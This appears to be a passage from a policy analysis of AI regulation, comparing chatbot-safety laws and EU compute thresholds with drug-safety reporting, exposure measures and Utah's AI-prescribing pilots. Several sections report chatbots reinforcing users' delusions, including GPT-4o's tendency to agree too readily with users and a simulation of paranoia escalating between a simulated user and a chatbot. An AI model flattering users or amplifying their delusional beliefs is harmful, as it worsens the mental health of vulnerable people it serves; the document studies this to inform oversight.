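Companies object that the definitions are too broad. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that SB 243 could cover a mainly commercial chatbot if customers could also use it for companionship. The law excludes bots that a company uses "only" for purposes such as customer service, so a shop's bot that also chats about a customer's weekend might not qualify for the exclusion. Sparzynski and Frei raised a similar concern about the original CHAT Act, which they thought might apply to language-learning apps and chatbots in video games.

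The sponsors of CHAT Act 2.0 responded by excluding customer service and video game chatbots. *Husted, Kim lead bipartisan bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots* (2026), from Sen. Jon Husted's office, presents these exclusions as an answer to industry concerns. The sponsors kept educational chatbots in the bill but gave them lighter duties. These changes answer much of the objection for specialised products, but less of it for general-purpose assistants. Some states cover those assistants broadly on purpose, while in others broad coverage creates uncertainty.

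The seriousness of the problem depends on the duties. A shop loses little if its chatbot has to display a notice after three hours, because almost no customer talks to it for that long. Age checks and risk assessments cost much more, and a company has to carry them out even if none of its users talks for long. The objection is therefore stronger against SB 1119 than against SB 243. OpenAI still supported SB 1119, but a company of its size can absorb such costs more easily than a start-up can.

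Another objection, which Sparzynski and Frei note, is that requiring regular announcements that a chatbot is artificial might count as compelled speech under the First Amendment. They add that a California Assembly committee thought a similar duty in SB 243 could survive such a challenge, and that the aim of protecting children may help.

The intervals are harder to defend. SB 243, New York's notification rule and CHAT Act 2.0 give no reason for requiring a reminder after one hour or three, and the choice also depends on the separate question of whether longer use causes harm. Husted and Kim's bill partly acknowledges this problem by ordering the National Institute of Standards and Technology to study how companion and mental health chatbots affect self-harm, manipulation and emotional dependency. But it sets no deadline for the study, and its intervals would take effect 180 days after enactment.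 The bill allows the Federal Trade Commission to make rules to carry it out, but does not expressly let the Commission change the intervals if the study finds them wrong.

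## How drug safety uses exposure

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm, chiefly after they go on sale. It depends on knowing how many people take a drug and for how long. Drug regulators have measured both the reach and the intensity of exposure for decades. They use these figures mainly to judge how dangerous a drug is, whereas AI laws with user thresholds use exposure to determine which companies have duties.

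### How many people try a drug before approval

ICH E1, an international guideline that took effect in Europe in 1995, covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. The text in the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) gives the number of people who should normally have taken such a drug before approval:

| Length of treatment | Patients | What the numbers can show |
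|---|---|---|
| Any length | About 1,500 | Short-term side effects that reach about 1% of patients within three months |
| Six months | 300 to 600 | Whether common side effects grow or fade, and delayed ones that affect roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients |
| One year | 100 | Serious harms that take more than six months to appear |

These numbers can vary. A company needs more patients if animal studies suggest that harm develops late, or if the drug offers only a small benefit. Fewer may be enough if few people have the disease. Among 200 new medicines, the median number of patients studied before approval was 1,708 for standard medicines and 438 for those for rare diseases.

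Even if none of the 1,500 patients comes to harm, the drug may still be dangerous. Suppose it seriously harms a share p of the people who take it. One patient escapes harm with probability 1 − p, and all n patients escape with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate of harm that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set this probability at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

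Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 1,500 patients take a drug and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3/1,500, or one in 500. If 100 patients take it for a year and none is harmed, the rate could be as high as 3%, the figure in the guideline.

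If a harm affects one person in 10,000, there is an 86% chance that none of the 1,500 patients would experience it. A company would need to see no cases among 30,000 people to rule it out with the usual confidence. The guideline says that trials are not expected to characterise harms rarer than about one in 1,000. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients because it required surveillance after the drug went on sale.

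An AI company could run a similar trial before releasing a companion chatbot, but the rule of three works only if someone would notice the harm and the harm would not have happened anyway. In any group of 1,500 people, some will become depressed during the year whether or not they talk to a chatbot, so a trial that looked for depression would need a comparison group, like the placebo group in a drug trial.

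### Exposure after approval

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and others send in when they suspect a drug has caused harm. The number of reports means little by itself, since a widely used drug will get more of them. Regulators therefore compare the number of reports with patient-years, the number of patients multiplied by the average number of years they took the drug.

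Suppose 20,000 people take drug A for an average of six months, and 30,000 take drug B for an average of two years. Regulators receive 40 reports of a side effect for A and 60 for B. A has 10,000 patient-years of use and B has 60,000, so A has four reports per 1,000 patient-years and B has one. Counting only users would make the drugs look equally risky, because each has two reports per 1,000 patients.

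A total in patient-years also doesn't show how long each person took the drug. A hundred people who take a drug for a year add up to 100 patient-years, and so do 1,200 people who take it for a month, but the second group can't reveal a harm that takes eight months to develop. This is why ICH E1 sets separate numbers of patients for six months and a year of treatment. A regulator that added up all the hours people spend with a chatbot would have the same problem.

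Often nobody knows the number of patient-years well enough. Regulators can then use disproportionality analysis, which compares reports with other reports. Here is an invented example:

| | Reports of liver injury | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver injury makes up 3% of the reports about drug X and 1% of the reports about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is 3% divided by 1%, or 3. One widely used rule flags a drug for review if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests chance is an unlikely explanation. Like a compute threshold used as an initial filter, this rule only selects cases for an expert to examine.

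The ratio shows only whether a harm is unusually common among a drug's reports, so reports of other side effects can hide the harm. If drug X also caused 1,000 reports of rashes, liver injury would fall to 1.5% of its reports and the ratio to 1.5, even though the drug would be just as harmful to the liver.

For AI, the advantage of this method is that outsiders could use it without knowing how many users each chatbot has. They would need a shared database that sorted reports about different chatbots into the same categories. It would also need enough reports about smaller products, because if nearly all reports concerned ChatGPT, there would be little to compare it with.

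Drug companies also write periodic safety reports that compile the evidence on a drug. The standard EU schedule is every six months until the drug has been on sale for two years, then once a year for two years, then every three years, though regulators can set a different schedule. Each report includes sales figures and an estimate of how many people have taken the drug. In the United States, the reports are quarterly for three years after approval and then annual.

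### When the duty to report begins

None of these reporting duties requires a minimum number of patients. In the United States, a company must report serious and unexpected reactions during clinical trials, when only a few dozen people may have taken the drug. After approval, it has 15 days to report such a reaction. The schedule for periodic reports depends on time, and the reports become less frequent as experience with the drug accumulates. Regulators need exposure figures to interpret the reports, but not to decide who has to send them.

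User thresholds for AI do the opposite. Bills in Utah and Nebraska, for example, would have exempted chatbots with fewer than one million users from incident reporting. If a chatbot just below that threshold seriously harmed one user in 10,000 each month, it would harm about 100 people a month without having to report any of those incidents. If it grew steadily from zero to a million users over 20 months, it would harm about 1,000 people before the reporting duty began. A chatbot that stayed at 900,000 users would never have to report.

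Cost, the usual reason for exempting small services, is a weak reason to exempt them from incident reporting. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a company pays for reporting only when something goes wrong, and a regulator can ask for less paperwork for minor incidents. A small company still has to pay for a way to notice incidents, but it could start with an address for complaints and someone to read them.

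### A reporting system for AI

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments set up adverse event reporting for AI, modelled partly on the systems for drugs, vaccines and aircraft. Their main argument is that reporting can alert a regulator to harms it did not foresee. A report can describe anything that went wrong, including harms that nobody had thought to test for in a capability evaluation. Reports might also reveal a fault that several products share.

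They would make reporting mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, and begin with a narrow list of harms so that important reports don't get lost among trivial ones. The narrow list works against the aim of finding unforeseen harms, but voluntary reports can help if users are free to describe harms not on the list.

They would consider exempting a developer from mandatory reporting if it had tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary. This fits badly with experience from medicine, where a drug company has to keep reporting however well its trials went, because trials are too small to find rare harms. Chatbot trials of ordinary size have the same limitation.

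Underreporting is harder to solve. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory. If a chatbot harms 100 people a month and only one case in 20 leads to a report, the regulator hears of five. A company that makes reporting easy might also look more dangerous than a competitor that hides the form. Disproportionality analysis is less affected by underreporting than a simple rate is, provided that people underreport all harms to about the same degree, because the proportions then stay about the same.

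They suggest incentives such as confidential reporting or limited protection from penalties. The US aviation safety system takes confidential reports, but pilots and airlines have a strong common interest in avoiding crashes. A chatbot company may have less interest in revealing that its most devoted users are unwell.

Collecting news stories instead of first-hand reports causes other problems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to find and summarise news about AI incidents. One entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), lists a Danish study of patient records as an incident in which chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health. The researchers say they did not establish a direct causal link.

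### Chatbot harms in psychiatric records

The Danish researchers used notes that doctors and nurses had written for other purposes. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, they searched the files of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse. The notes ran from September 2022 to June 2025, and only 126 patients had notes containing any of the search terms. Two researchers assessed these notes separately and discussed the cases they disagreed on.

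Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The notes also included 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as for company when they were lonely.

Calculating a rate from the 38 cases requires the number of patients who used chatbots, but staff did not systematically ask about chatbot use. Dividing by all 54,000 patients gives 0.07%, but many of them may never have used a chatbot. Dividing by the 126 patients gives 30%, which is probably much too high, because staff had more reason to mention a chatbot if it was causing trouble.

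The result depends heavily on what one assumes:

| Assumed share of patients who used chatbots | Number of users | 38 cases as a share of users |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,700 | 1.4% |
| 25% | 13,500 | 0.28% |
| 50% | 27,000 | 0.14% |

Surveys don't show which row is closest. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German outpatient clinic, gives estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health. But these estimates come from the general population or from people who already use chatbots, and there are hardly any for psychiatric patients.

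The number of cases is also uncertain. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the research group, calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only what staff had written down. But some of the 38 might have become just as ill without a chatbot. Østergaard also thinks that part of the rise in cases over time came from staff paying more attention to chatbots. The study is good evidence that doctors should ask patients about chatbots, but it can't support a threshold of any particular size.

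Bergson, Vassall and colleagues did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee (*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, 2026). Among 215,712 patients in mental health care, they found 28 (0.013%) with a diagnosed psychotic disorder that chatbot use appeared to have worsened. For 17 of the 28, this was their first psychotic episode.

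The Danish figure of 0.07% is more than five times as high, but most of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Counting only the 11 patients with delusions would lower the Danish figure to 0.02%. Neither study has the number of chatbot users, so neither figure is a rate of harm from use.

Bergson and colleagues say their result converges with a figure from OpenAI, which reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of its weekly users, but this agreement means little. OpenAI's figure covers a single week and includes people who would have been ill anyway, while the Vanderbilt figure covers more than three years and includes only cases that a clinician connected with a chatbot. OpenAI at least has the right denominator, since it knows how many people use its product. A reporting rule could require companies to supply that number with their incident reports.

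### Where chatbots differ from drugs

A drug normally keeps the same active ingredient for as long as it is on sale, but a company can replace the model behind a chatbot from one week to the next and keep the product's name. In the Vanderbilt study, 24 of the 28 cases dated from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for agreeing too readily with its users. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, was more likely to challenge delusions. A rate for "ChatGPT" over several years would therefore mix products with different risks.

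Regulators could ask for the model version in every report and count users separately for each version. This would work for the biggest services. But if a companion app has 3,000 users and changes its model every month, a month without harm would still be consistent with a harm rate of up to one in 1,000, and the count would then start again. If a harm takes three months to develop, regulators could not clearly link it to one version.

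Chatbot use also has no agreed unit of dose. A milligram of a drug is the same in every tablet, but an hour with a chatbot might be spent on algebra or on discussing secret messages on television. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety, describes a minority of users who drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. For them, the direction of the conversation probably matters more than the total hours.

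The chatbot also adapts to the person using it. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose in *Technological folie à deux* that a user's beliefs and a chatbot's replies can reinforce each other. They ran 300 simulated ten-turn conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user, with varying levels of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. No humans took part, and the researchers had told the simulated chatbots which personality to adopt, so the result shows only that the mechanism is possible. If it operates in people, two users who spend the same amount of time with the same model could receive very different doses.

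Drug regulators classify side effects with a shared medical dictionary called MedDRA. Some chatbot harms, such as suicide attempts, fit into it easily, but others do not. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is a descriptive term and not an established diagnosis. The Vanderbilt raters agreed on 86% of their classifications, but they used a system that nobody has validated clinically. Milder effects, such as lost sleep or seeing less of other people, are even harder to define. A reporting law could reasonably start with deaths, suicide attempts and hospital admissions, and leave milder effects to research.

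### Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside medical rules because companies do not market them as medical products, as Dohnány and colleagues explain. AI systems that prescribe drugs are much closer to ordinary medicine, and Utah regulates two of them partly by exposure.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in October that the state had approved an AI system from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. The system offers only creams and other topical treatments, chosen from a preapproved list, to adults whose acne is not severe. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how oversight loosens as more people use it:

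| Stage | Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day |
| 3 | No number given | Reviews a sample every week |

In drug safety, roughly speaking, a company's duties are strictest for the first patient and become lighter as it gains experience. Utah's bill, with its one-million-user threshold, takes the reverse approach.

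The rule of three shows how much the state can learn at each stage. If none of the first 100 patients suffers a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. That much evidence seems enough for acne creams, which rarely do serious damage, but would be far too little for a system that prescribed heart medicine.

These numbers are better suited to finding common mistakes. Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If that rate holds in Utah, a physician would disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions and could stop them before patients received them. In the second stage, a physician could disagree with up to 20 prescriptions, but would review them only after patients had received them. Many of these disagreements may be harmless differences of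 opinion.

In addition to safeguards based on patient numbers, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla Health to monitor risks and report to the state, and forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service.

Utah's earlier pilot, with Doctronic, covers renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians review the system's output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the pilot was still in its first phase about three months after launch, and the state had received two monthly reports and heard of no serious incidents. Doctronic also sent the state an analysis of cases where its system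 and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". The state can get such evidence while a service is still small because the duty to report does not depend on the number of patients.

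## Does training compute still predict danger?

Utah can learn how safe an AI prescriber is by watching its first few hundred patients. A compute threshold has to work before a model has any users, so it relies on the prediction that the models with dangerous abilities are those trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The prediction fails if compute no longer tracks models' abilities, or if those abilities have little to do with the harm in question.

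### How closely compute tracks capability

Scaling laws let companies forecast a model's loss from its compute and data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) adds that loss correlates reasonably well with performance on economically valuable tasks, though models sometimes show abilities nobody predicted.

Epoch AI tested the relationship more directly because it needed to estimate the compute of models whose developers keep the figure secret. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve linking compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It then used the curves in reverse to estimate compute from scores, and took the median across benchmarks. To check the method, it left out known models and compared its estimates with the true figures:

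| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from test scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

Across all the models in the check, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly close given that the models' compute varied by a factor of about 50. But Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it did not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. The errors also put Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on the wrong side of the EU threshold, because both are below 10^25 but score like models above it.

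The relationship is harder to test on the leading models of late 2026, because their developers rarely publish compute figures. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, reported in October that the best open model for cyber tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Leading companies still pay for compute, and Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. However, that money also pays for serving customers, so it doesn't show how much of the companies' progress comes from larger training runs.

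### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding better training methods, model designs and data, so they need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability.

Estimates of training compute sometimes rely on a model's performance, as with Inflection-2.5, released in 2024. Its developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI lists the model at 10^25 because it outperforms Inflection-2, which used that much. This assumes that a better model from the same company used at least as much compute, which can be wrong if its algorithms improved.

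DeepSeek-V3 outscored GPT-4o in the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues. DeepSeek reported that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a third of the EU threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if that estimate is 2.2 times too high, GPT-4o used about five times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.

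The average yearly gain is hard to measure. Erben and colleagues say that the necessary experiments are prohibitively expensive, and suggest that regulators set aside money for targeted ones. Threefold a year is a common working assumption. The EU settled on its threshold in late 2023, so three years of gains at that rate would multiply to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Assumed gain per year | Compute needed now to match a 10^25 model of late 2023 | 2023 compute equivalent to 10^25 FLOP now |
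|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 4 times | 1.6 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

Under the middle assumption, the EU would have to lower its threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to keep covering every model as capable as the ones it had in mind in 2023. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, a training run of that size would cost about $260,000. The new threshold would be less than four times the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose, so the heaviest duties would apply to a large share of general-purpose models.

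A compute threshold that stays tied to one level of ability will therefore eventually cover almost everyone. A threshold that follows the frontier instead makes sense if society has adapted to what older models can do. This is plausible for software security, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. It is less obvious for biological weapons, because a model that could help a terrorist in 2023 could still do so in 2026, even if fifty better models existed by then.

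### Abilities that training compute misses

Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between training compute and capability. A model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts (for example, by running the code it wrote), and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Most of this computation counts toward the EU total. But the scaling laws behind the threshold describe pre-training, and an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add much more or much less capability than one spent on pre-training. Erben and colleagues cite this kind of change as a reason pre-training compute has become a worse guide to capability.

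Computation at the time of use, also called inference-time compute, doesn't count toward the total at all. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and it often does better if it has more time. A user can also run a model repeatedly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing a working cyberattack on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is:

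1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

Running a model 20 times on the same task doesn't change its training compute. Repeated attempts help most when the user can easily check which one worked. An attacker can test code in seconds, but testing a recipe for a toxin requires a laboratory. Inference-time compute therefore probably weakens a training-compute threshold more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

Caputo argues that the EU threshold may miss the real source of reasoning models' abilities unless regulators interpret "computation used for training" quite broadly. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The problem is likely to grow, because more computation is becoming available for running models. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity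 grew 2.6 times.

Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, causes a different problem. The European Commission leaves the training of the larger "parent" model out of the small model's total. Here is an invented example in which the parent's outputs stay private:

| Step | Compute (FLOP) | Counts toward the small model's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the parent model | 3 × 10^26 | No |
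| Generating 1 trillion tokens with the parent, which has 500 billion parameters | 1 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the parent's | 1.8 × 10^24 | Yes |

The small model's total is 2.8 × 10^24, well under the threshold, although its abilities come partly from a training run 30 times over the threshold. It will usually be weaker than its parent model overall, but it could be nearly as good at one task if the developer chose the data for that task. A developer might do this only to make the model cheaper to run, with no intention of avoiding the law.

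### Hooker's critique and the case for a rough filter

Researchers raised some of these objections before the EU threshold took effect. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, July 2024) called compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". It argued that much of the recent progress had come from better data and training techniques, that nobody could reliably predict which abilities would appear at which scale, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number.

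Much of Hooker's evidence consists of small models that beat large ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. But compute thresholds count operations, not parameters, which weakens this evidence against them. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than a model with 176 billion parameters trained on fewer than about 680 billion tokens. The smaller model in such a comparison may therefore have used more training compute. DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence for her point because it outscored GPT-4o with less compute, not just fewer parameters.

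Hooker also complained that the US threshold covered no model then in use and that the EU's would cover only a handful. Critics in Europe now complain that the EU threshold covers too many. Both complaints fit her broader warning that a fixed number works badly when what it measures changes quickly. She proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentile of each year's models, along with an index that combines several measures of risk.

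Supporters of compute thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler, argue that an initial filter only has to be roughly right. Erben and colleagues add that the EU threshold does not need to be perfect, because Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a dangerous model that falls below it.

This reply works well for false positives. The provider of a harmless model has to do some testing and can then contest the classification. It works less well for false negatives, because someone has to notice the dangerous model first. The duty to notify formally covers highly capable models below 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission says in its FAQ that it does not expect their providers to notify it unless it has designated them. Caputo predicted something like this when he wrote that the threshold would matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only clear cutoff. If a developer distils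 a dangerous model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission will have to find it through its own monitoring or a warning from the Scientific Panel.

### How many models are above the threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They first estimated how fast the total computation used for AI would grow. One source suggested 3.4 times a year and another 6.3 times. They gave the first three times as much weight:

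(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1

They then assumed that 40% of this computation would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided that training compute among large and small models in the proportions they had seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of the training compute.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% range |
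|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run | Not given | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 a year |

Current counts are less certain than these forecasts make them seem. Epoch AI's list has 33 models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that are probably below it. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the true number in late 2026 must be higher. Some secondary reports are misleading. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a technology site, put the number at 12 in April 2026. A month later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported that the number had more than doubled, to over 30. There were already about 30 such models in April 2025, so the apparent jump can't be due to many new models.

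None of these figures is the number of models with extra duties in the EU. Kumar and Manning point out that some models are available only outside the EU, in China for example, which inflates their forecast. Companies that modify a model may also become providers themselves, which could make the forecast too low. Kumar and Manning were unsure whether video generators count as general-purpose models. Commission guidelines have since indicated that they usually do, so the three on Epoch AI's list, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, are probably covered. A video generator is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, so different kinds of model trained with the same amount of compute aren't necessarily equally dangerous.

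The Commission also treats all versions a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the provider sells them under different names. If o1 came from the same run as GPT-4o, for example, Epoch AI's two entries would be one model under the Act. And providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, so most of the models on Epoch AI's list have another eight months.

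### The dispute over updating the EU threshold

France and Germany want a higher threshold to spare their companies, but there are other reasons to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 because they think 10^25 covers more models than regulators can examine thoroughly, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who often warns about catastrophic risks from AI, supported revising the threshold. Bengio also wanted the EU to add a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Act already lets providers contest it, so he may have had an easier or broader procedure in mind.

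The European Commission's stated purpose also favours a higher threshold. In a Q&A, it says it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". Going by Epoch AI's list, a threshold of 10^26 would do that, at least at first. Of the 25 models with a numerical compute estimate, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 are above it. The eight without an estimate include strong models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could be on either side.

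The effect wouldn't last. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 81 models will have passed 10^26 by the end of 2028, and the EU would have the same argument again. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. A relative threshold keeps the number of models manageable, but a developer can't be sure whether its model will be covered, because that depends on what competitors train, and competitors may keep their compute secret. A relative threshold would also cover about 15 models a year regardless of how many were dangerous.

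Raising the threshold would also leave out more of the efficient models that it already has trouble catching. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is below 10^25. To cover models between 10^25 and 10^26 that turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would have to designate many more individually. *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, a CERRE issue paper, makes the more basic objection that compute thresholds may not reliably capture risk and could lock in particular technologies and business models. That is a reason to rely on them less, wherever the EU sets the number.

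The Commission has been slow to decide. It planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk. This order is awkward because a higher compute threshold would make the other routes to classification more important. In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still had not committed to a change.

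The threshold appears to remain at 10^25. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, lists no new threshold among its milestones. The European Commission's announcement in July that enforcement was about to begin mentions neither a new threshold nor any model that it has designated individually. There is no official confirmation that the Commission has ever used its power to designate a model below the threshold.

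### Catastrophic misuse and emotional harm

Training compute still gives some indication of which models will first be able to help with catastrophic misuse. Planning a cyberattack or solving problems in a biology laboratory takes many difficult steps, and the companies with the most compute tend to release the models best at such work. If GLM-5.3 is typical, regulators that test the leading closed models have about half a year to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar cyber abilities. After that, the compute threshold becomes less useful, because better algorithms and distillation let more developers reach the same ability with less compute.

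A dangerous ability does not lead directly to harm. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. This is mildly reassuring about everyday crime, but a survey of individuals provides little evidence about attacks on companies or governments, and none about the chance of a rare disaster.

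Emotional harm requires much less ability. A companion chatbot has to talk fluently and warmly and remember what the user told it, which models trained with well below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP can do. Dohnány and colleagues simulated shared paranoia using only GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Hooker cites evidence that larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private information, so size matters for some everyday harms, but this pattern already appears in models far below the EU threshold.

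GPT-4o is weak evidence for a link between compute and emotional harm. Epoch AI puts its training compute above 10^25 FLOP, and most of the psychosis cases in the Vanderbilt study date from after its release, but its tendency to agree with users has more to do with how OpenAI trained it to respond than with how much compute it used. GPT-5.2 Instant did better in simulations, which suggests that a more capable model can be safer in this respect. A start-up could run a virtual boyfriend on a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, and raising that threshold to 10^26 would make no difference to the people who use it every night.

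## Does harm follow the number of users or the hours each spends?

Training compute is a poor guide to emotional harm, so a law meant to prevent that harm needs some measure of exposure instead. But a service can have high reach (many users) and low intensity (little time per user), or the reverse. Suppose ten million people use one chatbot for three minutes a day, and 250,000 people use another for two hours a day. Each group spends a total of 30 million minutes a day, but only the first service would cross a threshold of one million users.

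Which service does more harm depends on the dose-response relation, meaning how the chance or severity of harm changes as exposure rises. Here are four possibilities:

| How one person's harm depends on daily time | Result |
|---|---|
| It rises in proportion to time | Both services do equal harm |
| It rises with the square of time | The second does 40 times as much |
| It begins only after an hour | The second does all of it |
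| It rises with the square root of time, so the first minutes matter most | The first does about six times as much |

In the second row, for example, each heavy user spends 40 times as long and suffers 40 × 40 = 1,600 times the harm, but there are a fortieth as many heavy users. A reminder after three hours makes the most sense if harm rises steeply at some point, as in the third row. A threshold based on the number of users makes more sense if the first or last row is right.

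### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that recorded how long people used a chatbot and how they fared. The results cover the 981 people who completed the trial. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

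After the first five minutes, participants decided how long to continue, so time spent was not randomised. Those who spent more time each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and had more signs of problematic use, even after adjusting for their starting scores. These results are correlations, as in an ordinary survey.

The correlations are also fairly weak. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and the change in how much people socialised, so time accounts for less than 5% of the variation. When they divided participants into ten groups by time spent, the heaviest users had significant falls in socialising and rises in dependence. Harm may rise faster at high use, or the heaviest users may have differed from the others in some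 way the trial didn't measure.

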